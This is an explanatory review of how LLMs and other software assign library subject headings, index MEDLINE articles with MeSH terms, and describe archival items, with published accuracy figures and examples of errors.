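- The suggestion was only a subdivision, without its main heading.

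Many of these "wrong" suggestions were therefore partly right. A heading that needs a place added is much less trouble than one on the wrong topic, but both counted as wrong. The complaint about order applied only to strings the LLM wrote, presumably because the alternatives from the vector search came ready-made from the authority file.

The catalogers who tested the prototypes were enthusiastic about using AI in their work, according to the Library of Congress. They were volunteers, however, and may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

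### A test of three chatbots

Any cataloger can use a free chatbot without fine-tuning a model, which few libraries are able to do. In a 2023 survey cited by Dobreski and Hastings, 13 of 26 universities reported using ChatGPT for cataloging, although many respondents felt that such tools didn't make them more productive. Early results were poor. In *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment*, Chow, Kao and Li (2024) asked ChatGPT to assign headings to 30 theses and dissertations based on their titles and summaries. According to Holstrom, the MARC formatting was right 90 percent of the time, but the headings were valid for only 23.3 percent of the records.

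Dobreski and Hastings wanted a test that others could repeat with later models. They took 98 exercises from *Essential Classification*, a textbook for beginning catalogers, and in May 2024 gave each one to the free versions of ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Microsoft Copilot (build 2024.5). Fifty of the exercises asked for a Library of Congress subject heading, usually from little more than a descriptive title. For example, the answer for *Chimpanzee: A Topical Bibliography* was *Chimpanzees--Bibliography*. When a chatbot offered several headings, Dobreski and Hastings graded the one closest to the textbook's answer. They also accepted near misses that cataloging software would correct automatically.

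| LCSH exercises | ChatGPT 3.5 | Copilot | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, out of 50 | 27 | 5 | 13 |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong: heading does not exist | 5 | 26 | 19 |
| Wrong: subdivision missing | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong: too narrow | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong: too broad | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong: incorrect topic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong: incorrect geographic subdivision | 1 | 0 | 1 |
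| All headings offered | 298 | 125 | 133 |
| Share of those that were valid | 63% | 52% | 48% |

The chatbots got the topic wrong in only 4 of their 101 wrong answers. Mostly, they failed to express it as a proper LCSH heading. Half of the wrong answers were headings that don't exist. Some of these had made-up subdivisions, as in *Deserts--China--Periodicals--In Chinese*, and one, *The greatest weddings of all time [with illustrations]--Weddings--Pictorial works*, included a book's title. Copilot and ChatGPT often left out subdivisions, while Gemini tended to add too many.

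ChatGPT led partly because it offered more headings, an average of six per question compared with 2.5 for Copilot and 2.9 for Gemini, and so had more chances to match the answer. Grading only the best heading also makes all three look more useful than they are, since a cataloger would have to sort through the rest. However, each chatbot got only one simple prompt, and a cataloger could have used a second to correct obvious errors, such as a title used as a heading.

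The chatbots did even worse on class numbers, with none getting more than 26 percent right in either of the two classification systems tested. Copilot classed a book on bush walking under hazardous materials and explained that walkers might carry camping fuel. An explanation like that can make a wrong answer seem well reasoned, so the cataloger has to spend time ruling it out.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The exercises are still useful as a baseline, although later models may have been trained on the answers, which are published in the textbook and partly in the article.

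### Whether the programs copied existing records

A program can get good results on published books without doing any subject analysis, by reproducing headings that a cataloger has already assigned. Library catalogs are public, so an LLM's training data may include a book's record. The headings may also be in the book itself, because the Library of Congress catalogs many books before publication and publishers print the resulting data on the copyright page. LC Labs used many such books in its experiment, and at the end it listed both possibilities as open questions.

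In the first phase, the models did extremely well on the Library of Congress control number, which the Library issues for each record. They could hardly have extracted this number from an e-book unless it was printed there, most likely in a cataloging block, so they were probably reading at least part of the block. But if they had consistently copied the subject headings from these blocks, they should have scored much higher than 50 percent on subjects.

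Holstrom examined copying more directly by giving the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot ten each of well-known books, obscure books, books that don't exist, and online articles supplied in full. The invented books had no records to copy, and the articles probably had none. Holstrom checked every heading, including whether it was authorized (approved for use in LCSH).

| Kind of work | Unauthorized headings, Copilot | Unauthorized headings, ChatGPT |
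|---|---|---|
| Well-known books | 27 of 92 (29%) | 22 of 87 (25%) |
| Obscure books | 33 of 94 (35%) | 23 of 91 (25%) |
| Invented books | 41 of 83 (49%) | 19 of 72 (26%) |
| Full-text articles | 46 of 91 (51%) | 24 of 90 (27%) |

Copilot did much worse on works that probably had no existing records to copy. Holstrom concludes that both chatbots, especially Copilot, relied heavily on such records, but ChatGPT's error rate barely changed across kinds of work. The counts therefore support the conclusion for Copilot but offer little support for it for ChatGPT. They also come from one person's judgments of a small number of works.

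For Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, one of the well-known books, six of Copilot's ten headings matched the Library of Congress record exactly, including *Cancer--Patients--Virginia--Biography*. ChatGPT produced *Cancer--Patients--United States--Biography* instead. Holstrom found this more impressive, though less accurate, because it suggests that ChatGPT had done something other than look up the answer. Copilot also gave a correct class number for Noble's book and cited a PDF of the book's opening pages, where the number is printed.

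Catalogers routinely copy good records, and this is often the right thing for a library to do. But a test on well-known books will overstate how well a program handles the books that most need cataloging, those without records.

### Tests from late 2024 to 2026

*Prompting Generative AI to Catalog* (Aycock, 2025) describes a cataloging project at Texas State University, which had nearly 100 volumes of conference proceedings as e-books. Neither the vendor nor WorldCat had records for them. In December 2024, Aycock began uploading their title pages and tables of contents to CatalogerGPT, a version of ChatGPT set up to write MARC records.

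CatalogerGPT made mistakes even in the parts of a record that programs usually get right. It shortened one ISBN from 13 digits to nine and gave the dates of a conference held on June 11–16, 2023, as June 4–9. It also invented titles of conference papers, and some of its subject headings were unauthorized even when the prompt asked for valid ones. Aycock got better results by including a finished record as an example, but CatalogerGPT copied a coding mistake from the example into the new record.

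After more than 25 prompts, Aycock judged the tool barely worthwhile. The free version allowed only three records a day, while Aycock drafted nine by hand in 15 minutes. That difference is mostly due to the daily limit, which a paid subscription would have lifted, but Aycock still had to check the ISBN, title, headings and several other fields of every generated record.

Research published in 2026 suggests that better prompts improve formatting more than subject headings. *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (2026) compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Copilot on a small set of works. Including detailed cataloging rules and sample records in the prompt improved the structure of the output, but all four models still had trouble with subject headings. Han (2026) repeated tests over time and found that subject headings remained a problem. Han also describes the difficulty of deciding how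 much detail to put in a prompt. Aycock had encountered this difficulty too. When the instructions were very specific, CatalogerGPT left out everything they didn't mention, including subject headings. Sun published another evaluation, *Evaluating AI-Generated Subject Terms for Cataloging Assistance*, in November 2026.

Tang's test, the largest of the 2026 tests, used a sample of 2,002 books in many languages. A general-purpose LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identified only as "deepseek-chat," wrote headings without access to a list of approved terms. Its F1 was 0.161 for exact headings and 0.384 when only the main heading had to match. So it often found the right general topic but not the exact heading, much like the chatbots in 2024. Stronger models might do considerably better.

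### Checking headings against the authority file

Since so many errors are headings that don't exist, an obvious remedy is to look up each one. Tang and Jiang do this with the Library of Congress's Linked Data Service, a public website that software can search. An LLM proposes terms for a book, a program searches for each term in the authority file, and the LLM uses the results to revise its list. For Noble's book, the search would find no heading *Racism in technology*, and the LLM could choose from any related headings the search returned.

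Tang also made a browser extension for this purpose. According to *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, the extension uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and shows the cataloger the search results before the model makes its final recommendations.

Lookup works well for main headings but not for complete strings, many of which are not in any file. In Tang's sample, only 41 percent of the correct headings existed as complete entries in the vocabulary, although 85 percent had a main heading that did. Many of the remaining 15 percent were probably names, which are in a separate file. A program that rejected every string it couldn't find would reject most of the correct answers. This may be why the DeepSeek model did worse when it had to choose from a list of existing headings (an exact F1 of 0.118) than when it wrote its own.

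Chan reached a similar conclusion in early tests at the University of Toronto, using a program with 16 search tools to connect Anthropic's model Claude to the Library's authority data. For the first six results of each LCSH search, the program also checks whether a cataloger may add a place to the heading, which prevents a common mistake. But Claude still had to build the strings, and when Chan asked it to justify them, it cited its training instead of the rules. An LLM's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but Chan's larger point, that the authority file lacks some of the rules for building strings, doesn't depend on it. For example, the file doesn't list everything that may follow *Painting, Canadian*. Those rules are in the Library's *Subject Headings Manual*.

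Chan is therefore converting the manual from PDFs into short, labeled passages that software can search. For each string, the system would search only the passages on the relevant kind of heading and retrieve those closest in meaning to the question. Claude would have to cite the manual section it used for each decision so that a cataloger could check it. Chan plans to compare six setups, from Claude alone to Claude with both the authority file and the labeled manual, but had no results as of August 2026.

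### Checking strings against the rules

Miller's validator, released in November 2026, checks headings that a person or program has already written. Miller extracted 3,628 rules from the manual and added summaries of 519 editorial meetings, which record more than 1,000 decisions about particular strings. Code applies the mechanical rules. An LLM, Claude Haiku 5.5, answers only the narrow questions that require judgment and never decides whether the heading as a whole is valid.

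Miller's example *Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History* shows why both parts are necessary:

1. The manual's general rule, in section H 1095, allows catalogers to add *History* to topical headings. By that rule, the string is fine.
2. Section H 1647 makes an exception for art. In Miller's reading, *History* is for works about an art form as a whole, so it can't follow a heading that limits the art to a particular group or period.
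3. The answer therefore depends on whether *Art, Early Renaissance* is an art form limited to a period. A person can see that it is, but code would need a list of every such heading, and no complete list exists. This is the question for the LLM.
4. If the answer is yes, the exception applies and the string is invalid.

Miller first says that the heading is limited to a period and later says that it isn't. The second statement is probably a slip, because the string would be valid if it were true. A string's validity can therefore depend on one small judgment.

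The validator gives each verdict a confidence score from 0 to 1 and can also mark a string as questionable. It rejected *Sweden--Economic conditions--History* with a confidence of 0.95 because the manual never allows *History* after that subdivision. It marked *Social change--United States--Finance* as questionable, with a score of 0.7. A check that uses the LLM costs about a fifth of a cent, so a library could afford to check every new heading this way.

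In Miller's test on approved headings, the validator made only one mistake. That test measured how often it rejects valid headings. Measuring how often it accepts invalid ones would require strings with known mistakes, ideally the kind that LLMs make.

### Valid headings that do not fit the book

None of these checks involves reading the book. *Digital divide* would pass all of them because it exists and breaks no rule, and so would *Butterflies* for a book about the naming of butterflies. In Dobreski and Hastings' test, 38 of ChatGPT's 50 graded headings were valid but only 27 were acceptable answers, so at least 11 headings would have passed a perfect validator even though they didn't match what the exercise called for.

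A heading can also conflict with details inside the book. Some catalogers in the LC Labs experiment objected that a heading named one place when the book covered several. A program given only the title is unlikely to detect this kind of error. *Leave the Judgment to Me* cites the warning in the Library's manual that titles may be misleading, cryptic or more general than the work.

Validation could even make some errors harder to see. *Racism in technology* is not an approved heading, but it describes Noble's book rather well. If a program replaced it with the approved heading *Digital divide*, the record would look more correct but be less accurate. Keeping the original phrase as well could reduce this risk. Tang and Jiang report a proposal to put useful but unapproved terms in MARC field 653, which is for uncontrolled keywords. Readers could then find the book by searching for the phrase,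 though the phrase wouldn't bring together other books on the topic.

A validator also cannot detect missing headings. Holstrom judged that ChatGPT's headings left out important topics for six of the ten articles it received in full. Human catalogers omit topics too. The Library of Congress gave *Biking Uphill in the Rain*, a history of cycling in Seattle, only two headings, one for cycling and one for urban transportation. The chatbots suggested *Public health and transportation* and *Climate change and urban planning*. A validator would reject both because neither is an approved heading, but Holstrom thought they might remind a cataloger of topics missing from the original record.

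## What happened when MEDLINE automated its indexing

The Library of Congress concluded that its cataloging tools needed human review, but the US National Library of Medicine, which produces MEDLINE, has people review only part of its software's work. Since April 2022, that software has assigned MeSH terms to every new MEDLINE article. It chooses from a fixed list, so it can assign a wrong term or miss a correct one, but it can't invent terms.

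### From suggestions to full automation

Human indexers used to consult the full text of each article and give it roughly 10 to 15 terms. In 2002, the library began showing them optional suggestions from a program called the Medical Text Indexer. Indexers' use of the suggestions rose from about 16 percent that year to 62 percent in 2014, according to figures cited by Wilson (2025) in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*.

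In 2011, the program began doing the first round of indexing for 14 journals, and people checked the results. The library piloted fully automatic indexing with 8 journals in 2019, then extended it to 40 percent of journals in 2021 and to all of them by April 2022 (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, *Filtering failure*, 2025). In April 2024 it replaced this version, called MTIA, with MTIX, which works quite differently.

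The National Library of Medicine automated MEDLINE indexing because its indexers could not keep up with more than a million new articles a year. It says the backlog peaked at over 850,000 articles. Human indexing was also expensive, at about $10 per article according to an estimate cited in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025). When the library announced full automation in *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021), it set a goal of indexing articles within 24 hours.

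The library has largely met that goal. According to the National Library of Medicine, articles indexed by people in fiscal year 2021 waited an average of 145 days, while automatic indexing takes about one day. Elsewhere the library puts the earlier wait at one to three months. The wait mattered because a search by MeSH term can't find an article that has no terms yet.

### How MTIA chose terms

MTIA combined word matching with the reuse of terms from similar records. It worked from an article's title and abstract, roughly as follows:

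1. It searched the text for MeSH terms, their synonyms and other trigger phrases.
2. It found similar articles in MEDLINE and collected terms that those articles had.
3. It ranked the candidates, for example by how often the matching words occurred and whether they were in the title.
4. It applied hundreds of rules that people had written over many years, often in response to indexers' complaints.

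The word *patients* normally triggered the term *Humans*, but one rule blocked this in veterinary journals, where the patients are usually animals.

The library set MTIA to favor precision over recall, so it often assigned only seven or eight terms, well below the human average.

### How MTIX learned from earlier records

MTIX is a neural network and has no such list of rules for most terms. Instead, it learns from past records, as Omikuji and other classifiers do. The library trained it on millions of MEDLINE records from 2007 to 2022, all indexed by people. It uses the title, abstract, journal and year, and assigns about 13 terms per article.

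MTIX contains three models, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024). One is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. The other two are versions of BiomedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical writing. They receive the article's title, abstract and journal name, and the names of candidate terms. MTIX averages the three models' predictions and marks the highest-scoring terms as the article's major topics.

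This design can recognize a topic even when the words are out of order or far apart. For example, the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024) says that MTIX can assign *Hip Fractures* to an article about "complex fractures and dislocations of the hip." MTIX can also predict some terms that the abstract doesn't directly support. The indexers who made its training records had access to full articles, so it could learn that a certain kind of drug trial is usually indexed with both *Male* and *Female* even when the abstract mentions neither. Such a prediction will often be right, but presumably not for a trial that enrolled only men.

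Like other classifiers, MTIX has trouble with terms missing from its training records. The library revises MeSH every year, but people no longer index enough articles to supply examples of the new terms. So when the library introduced MTIX, it planned to handle new terms with word matching and rules, much as MTIA had done.

Neither program has had access to the full text. Many of the library's agreements with publishers don't allow it to process articles this way, and many articles are too long for the models in MTIX. The programs can therefore miss information that the abstract leaves out, such as a drug's side effects when they were not the main subject of a trial. When a user raised this problem, the library agreed that it could affect searches but had no specific remedy to suggest.

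### The library's own accuracy tests

The library compared both programs with human indexing on test sets of about 32,000 to 40,000 articles. The table gives the overall results and the F1 scores for check tags and publication types, two groups of terms that searchers use heavily. Check tags, such as *Humans*, *Female* and *Aged*, describe a study's participants. Publication types include *Clinical Trial*.

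| Measure | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all terms | 74% | 76% |
| Recall, all terms | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all terms | 58% | 74% |
| F1, check tags | 62% | 87% |
| F1, publication types | 67% | 88% |

MTIA missed half of the terms that indexers had chosen. MTIX missed a little over a quarter, with no loss of precision.

In *NLM Office Hours* (2022), the National Library of Medicine had reported much better results for MTIA, with 94 percent precision and 86 percent recall on about 20,000 articles. But in that test, curators (former indexers who now review the software's work) corrected MTIA's list using only the title and abstract. Topics that appeared only in the full text didn't count as missing, and the curators may have overlooked other omissions because they started from a finished list. When the library compared MTIA with about 500,000 human-indexed records, precision was about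 80 percent and recall was between 52 and 60 percent.

Comparison with human indexing has the opposite weakness, because it counts reasonable alternatives as errors. To find out how much this mattered, the library asked indexers to examine MTIX's apparent errors on 185 articles, with the full text available. They judged almost two-thirds of the extra terms to be as good as or better than the original indexing, and only 12 percent to be plainly wrong. Counting the good ones as correct raised precision from 72 to 88 percent. But almost two-thirds of the missing terms were real omissions, and recall rose by only two points, to 69 percent.

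Most of the indexing terms MTIX adds to a record are relevant, but a fair number of terms that belong there are missing. This pattern is believable, even though the sample was small and the library was evaluating its own product.

### Important concepts that MTIA missed

Some missing terms matter much more than others. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, four Canadian medical librarians, tested whether MTIA had at least captured each article's main concepts. They drew 50 random records from each of 20 days in February and March 2023, all indexed by MTIA without human review. After removing duplicates, they had 998 records. They excluded 287 that gave too little information or were outside clinical health, leaving 711.

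Two librarians assessed each record. They read the title and abstract, wrote down the concepts they would use to search for the article, and only then looked at MTIA's terms. Two members of the team settled disagreements.

| Result | Records | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concepts covered | 377 | 53.0% | An article on heart disease risk in people with HIV had terms for all three concepts |
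| Important concept missing | 307 | 43.2% | An article on an educational video about hives had no term for education |
| Term too general | 68 | 9.6% | An article on oxygen therapy had *Oxygen* instead of *Oxygen Inhalation Therapy* |
| Subheading on the wrong term | 17 | 2.4% | *Drug therapy* was attached to itching, which was a side effect of the drug |

In all, 334 records (47 percent) had a problem, and some had more than one. An article about flu vaccination after heart attacks and similar events had terms for influenza, vaccination and Canada but none for heart disease. Someone searching by MeSH term for vaccination in heart patients would have missed it.

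The lack of full text can't explain these omissions, because the librarians identified the concepts from the same titles and abstracts that MTIA used. However, the 47 percent figure doesn't measure how much worse MTIA was than people, because the study had no human-indexed records for comparison and a single missing concept was enough to fail a record. The librarians were expert searchers but not trained indexers, and they didn't check whether the two people assessing a record had the same concepts in mind.

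Between the start of 2021 and September 2022, the library received 147 queries about possible indexing errors while indexing more than two million articles. It presented this low number as reassuring, but users can't report errors that keep articles out of their search results.

*Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) describes a new version of the study that uses a large random sample of records indexed by MTIX. This time, the librarians will agree on each article's concepts before looking at its indexing terms. The results were forthcoming in June 2026, so the library's own recall figures remain the main evidence on how much MTIX leaves out.

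### Words with more than one meaning

MTIA also added terms that had nothing to do with an article. The record for the educational video about hives included *Copper*, probably because the authors had shortened "chronic urticaria" to CU, and Cu is the chemical symbol for copper. An article on genital warts shaped like cauliflowers got *Brassica*, the plant group that includes cauliflower. A study of malnutrition among older adults in Ethiopia got *Infant, Newborn*. MEDLINE contains about ten times as many articles on malnutrition among Ethiopian infants, and MTIA had probably taken the term from those.

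Wilson measured how often this happened with one term, *Malus*, the scientific name for apple trees. In June 2024, Wilson retrieved all 1,705 records that had been given the term automatically, without human review, and checked whether each was about real apples. The term was wrong for 135 of them, or 7.9 percent. Eight more were uncertain because Wilson couldn't get the full articles.

Figures of speech, such as "bad apples" and "comparing apples to apples," caused 80 of the errors. Another 50 came from names and technical terms, including 23 references to the company Apple and 8 to the Miyake-Apple technique, a way of filming cataract surgery. Acronyms caused four errors, and a mention of Isaac Newton caused one.

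The error rate was much higher in older records. Among records for articles published from 2015 to 2019, 35 of 63 were wrong, compared with 94 of 1,475 for articles from 2020 to 2024. One likely reason is that the library automated indexing for comments years before it did so for research articles, and comments tend to have more playful titles.

Wilson chose *Malus* because *apple* has so many other uses, so most terms probably have a lower error rate. An extra term of this kind is usually only a nuisance, because a searcher can see at a glance that an article about computers is irrelevant. A wrong term does more harm when it replaces the right one. In May 2025, a *Nature Cancer* editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" had the terms *Football* and *Athletic Performance* but none for cancer.

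MTIX had indexed 82 of Wilson's records, all correctly. At the 5 or 6 percent error rate of recent years, the chance of this would have been about 1.5 percent or less, so MTIX almost certainly handles *apple* better than MTIA did. But 82 records are too few to show that it never makes the mistake, since a program that got 2 percent of such records wrong would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 82 right.

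### How a search filter removes human studies

Indexing errors have more serious effects when software acts on the terms before anyone sees the results. This happens in systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a medical question. A broad search for trials of a treatment also returns many experiments on animals, and reviewers often remove these with a filter recommended by Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews. In Ovid, a widely used interface for searching MEDLINE, it looks like this:

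`exp animals/ not humans.sh`

The first part finds every record with the term *Animals* or any narrower term, such as *Mice*. In MeSH, *Humans* is one of those narrower terms, so the second part takes out the records that have it. What remains should be studies of animals only, and the reviewer removes these from the search results. If *S* is the set of search results, *A* the records with any animal term and *H* the records with *Humans*, the reviewer keeps

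$$S \setminus (A \setminus H)$$

where the backslash means "without."

Suppose a trial tests whether eating salmon lowers patients' blood pressure. Its fate depends on two terms:

| Has *Salmon* | Has *Humans* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | Kept |
| No | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Removed |

The filter removes any record that has an animal term but not *Humans*, so reviewers never see its title. It removes a trial involving only patients only if the indexing program both leaves out *Humans* and adds an unsuitable animal term. If an article reports both a mouse experiment and a trial in patients, *Mice* is correct, so leaving out *Humans* is enough to remove it.

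Askin and colleagues measured how often this happened. They ran Cochrane's search for randomized trials on MEDLINE articles from 2021 and 2022, when the library was still switching to automatic indexing, and collected the records that the filter removed. Two people then screened each record for human studies, which they defined broadly enough to include laboratory work on human cells.

| Who indexed the records | Removed records screened | Human studies among them | Clinical randomized trials in humans |
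|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| Software, then human review | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| People only | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

The filter wrongly removed human studies nearly twice as often when software alone had done the indexing as when people had. For randomized clinical trials, which this search is meant to find, the rate was almost seven times as high, though that ratio is imprecise because the human-indexed group had only five such trials. The three groups also contained different articles, whose subjects may explain some of the difference.

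The most common cause was an article that included both human and animal research, which led human indexers to make the same error. Other causes were more typical of software. In 32 of the 205 cases, the abstract mentioned earlier work on animals, a cause that explained none of the errors in the human-indexed group. Another 39 involved animal products, and 17 of those were studies of diet, like the salmon trial above. Three abstracts mentioned animals only to say that the authors had excluded them, and a few used phrases such as "click a mouse."

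Askin and colleagues found that human trials made up 1.38 percent of the records that the filter removed. They suggest that the filter could remove one human trial for every 100 automatically indexed records in a set of search results, but this overstates the problem because a search also returns many records that the filter keeps. The study doesn't show what proportion of all human trials the filter removed. Even so, losing one trial can matter when a review has only a few.

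### The same filter after MTIX

Two years after MTIX came into use, the same team published a follow-up with a much better result, *Still a filtering failure?* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2026). The team repeated the search for records from May to December 2024 that MTIX had indexed without human review. The filter removed 2,285 of them. Two people again screened every record, using the same definition of a human study.

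Only 25 were human studies, or 1.1 percent, about a quarter of MTIA's rate and half the rate for human indexers in the earlier study. The most common cause was again an article that combined human and animal research, where *Humans* is easy to leave out.

The result fits the library's own tests, in which MTIX had F1 scores of 96 percent for *Humans* and 92 percent for *Animals*. Indexers had used these terms very consistently, so MTIX had good examples to learn from. The samples are large enough that the difference between 1.1 and 2.2 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. But the human indexers had worked on different articles, from earlier years, and nobody has compared them with MTIX on the same articles. The follow-up also gives no separate figure for clinical randomized trials, where MTIA had done worst.

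Most of the evidence that automation makes this filter unsafe no longer applies to new articles. This does not show that MTIX is reliable for MeSH as a whole, because *Humans* and *Animals* are among the terms it handles best. The library says that MTIX is weaker on abstract topics that indexers described differently, and that it is more likely to omit such a term than to assign a wrong one.

### Records that MTIA left behind

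Replacing MTIA didn't correct the records it had already indexed. Askin and colleagues found that curators had fixed some of the wrongly indexed articles from their first study, but others were still wrong years after publication, and the filter still removes them. Hundreds of reviews published during the MTIA period used Cochrane's search strategy. It isn't known whether the missing studies would have changed any of their conclusions, and some reviewers may have found them in other databases.

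The obvious remedy is to run MTIX on the old records. In June 2024, the National Library of Medicine was planning to do this, but it didn't want to overwrite corrections that people had made (*NLM Office Hours*, 2024). Re-indexing would also change the terms attached to articles, so the searches that systematic reviewers publish for others to repeat would return different results.

Other filters may have similar problems. Searchers also use check tags to limit results by age or sex, and Askin reported in 2025 that the use of several of these terms fell sharply while MTIA was in operation. *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, a pilot study of 20 articles, had already found that an early version of the software tended to rank *Male* above *Female*. Askin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect on searches. Errors may also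 reach Embase, another medical database, which takes its terms for some articles from MEDLINE.

Askin and colleagues therefore advise against relying on MeSH terms alone when a search covers the MTIA years. Adding a search for words in titles and abstracts will recover many of the missed articles but also return more irrelevant ones. They also suggest that authors can help by writing clearer abstracts and supplying keywords.

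### What people still check

Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications about the software. They found that its reported F1 score had nearly doubled, from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024, but concluded that automated indexing was not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. National Library of Medicine researchers were first authors of 42 of the publications, so much of this evidence comes from the institution that built the system. Giustini and colleagues didn't formally assess the studies' quality. They also attribute the 135 *Malus* errors to MTIX, although Wilson found none among the records MTIX had indexed.

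The review reports that about a third of records still need human curation to correct errors and add missing concepts. When the library introduced MTIX, it said that curators would review roughly a third of automatically indexed articles. They select these mainly by type and subject, with priority for clinical trials, systematic reviews, and articles about genes and proteins, so the figure is not an error rate. Many of the records they open may need no changes, and some of the other two-thirds surely contain mistakes. Neither the review nor the library's announcement gives the share that curators correct.

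The review is also fairly light. According to a message that Askin and colleagues quote, curators generally don't add missing terms outside a narrow set, and they leave a term in place unless they are sure it is wrong. Since MTIX's main weakness is missing terms, the review will do little to fix that for most subjects.

Librarians can sometimes get indexing errors fixed by reporting them. *Characterizing curation* (2026) reports that, after complaints, the phrase "red flags" in an abstract stopped producing the term *Emblems and Insignia*. The same presentation notes that an article's indexing can change from one day to the next without notice. A reviewer who repeats a search and gets different results may have no easy way to find out why.

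## Machine-written summaries and archival descriptions

MEDLINE's software takes its terms from MeSH, but an LLM that writes a summary has no list to choose from. If one wrote that Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* was about a tobacco farmer from Kentucky, software couldn't reject the sentence the way it can reject an invented heading, because there is no file of approved summaries. A cataloger might still notice that the book's headings mention Virginia, or compare the summary with the publisher's. A letter or photograph in an archive usually has no such record to compare with, so an invented detail is more likely to go unnoticed.

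### How archives describe their holdings

Libraries mostly hold published works, which have title pages and have often been cataloged by other libraries. Archives hold letters, photographs, minutes and business files that may exist nowhere else. Many of these have no title, date or named author, so an archivist has to work these out from the item and what is known about its origin.

Archivists save time by describing materials in groups. A finding aid, the guide to an archival collection, typically describes the whole collection, then its series and folders. James (2025), reporting on an OCLC working group in *Exploring AI uses in archives and special collections*, gives "45 linear feet" and "several pamphlets in French" as typical wording. Volunteers and students have often written the captions and transcripts for single items, but only for selected material.

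Grouping also preserves context. A photograph in a folder labeled "Plum Island" doesn't need a caption to say where it was taken. But once an archive puts its scans online, a search can return the photograph without the folder, so each item needs its own title, date and description. *Metadata and digital description (2026)*, a set of teaching slides, makes this contrast between archival description and the item-level records in JSTOR, a digital library of scholarly works and primary sources, and notes that JSTOR's records don't preserve context well.

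### How a misreading reaches the title, date and names

Software usually describes a scanned item in steps:

1. A model reads any writing in the scan and produces a transcription.
2. A model writes a title and summary, using the transcription and often the image.
3. The software puts names and dates into separate fields, which readers use to search and filter.

A mistake in the first step can affect everything after it. In *ViSTA Testing*, Facklam (2025) measured how often this happened at Northeastern University. In January 2025, a tool built there used Google's Gemini to describe 100 photographs of Plum Island, Massachusetts, from the *Boston Globe*'s library. Gemini received the front and back of each photograph, including the handwritten notes and stamps on the back.

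| Part of the record | Fully correct | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 87 of 100 | 6 misrepresented the subject |
| Abstract | 72 of 100 | 13 misrepresented the subject |
| Photographer | 73 of the 94 named on the backs | 15 missing |
| Date | 64 of the 99 written on the backs | 9 wrong, most of the rest missing |

The transcriptions were good. Half had errors in less than 0.8 percent of their characters, and 42 had none at all. But transcription errors affected another part of the description 37 times, and in 17 cases they made a title or abstract seriously inaccurate.

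In one record about John Simmons, Gemini misread Plum Island as "Thurni Island" and repeated the name in the title and the abstract. In another, it placed him on "Churn Island." It interpreted ENCM, which followed his name, as "Engineer in Charge of Maintenance" in one record and "Engineering Construction Mechanic" in the other. The letters probably stood for master chief engineman, a Coast Guard rank.

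The usual measure of transcription quality hides the seriousness of such mistakes. The character error rate (CER) is

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and *N* is the number of characters in the correct text. Turning *Plum* into *Thurni* takes three substitutions and two insertions. In a text of 181 characters, about the average for these photographs, that is a CER of only 2.8 percent. Five small typos in ordinary words would have the same CER and probably mislead nobody.

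Reviewers can miss these errors too. For a photograph of a man and a dog on a beach, a person transcribed the photographer's name as Jack Sheahan, but Gemini gave it as Betsy Colby in the photographer field and Ted Dolly in the abstract. Facklam caught the first error but graded the abstract as completely accurate. Northeastern plans to use photographers' names and dates to determine copyright status, so a wrong name could affect whether the library can put a photograph online.

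Some of these errors are easy to find by checking names against a list. Facklam points out that a search for records without the folder's name would catch "Thurni Island," and the library is working on matching photographers' names to the newspaper's staff data. Neither check would catch the error in the beach photograph's title, where Gemini described the dog as a child. *Vidya (2026)*, a proposed system for automating archival work, requires LLM output to follow international archival standards. Those standards can help put a date in the right format and field, but they can't show that the date is correct.

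### Transcriptions that look right

Older optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn images of text into searchable text, often produce obvious nonsense when they can't read a word. Vision-language models (language models that can also process images) are more likely to produce a plausible word instead.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 transcription systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72 percent, while the best traditional program, DocTR, had 5.74 percent. But Qwen's mean CER was 11.17 percent, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23 percent, because it transcribed most pages very well but occasionally failed badly.

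The prompt included instructions to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text, but some models corrected spelling and invented text anyway. Qwen corrected the misspelled word *avejas* but left the misspelled *permamentes* unchanged, so a historian couldn't tell which spellings were original. Gardella and colleagues note that models are especially likely to invent names and dates because the surrounding words give little indication of what they should be. Names and dates are also among the most important details in this archive, which people use to investigate human rights abuses and identify victims.

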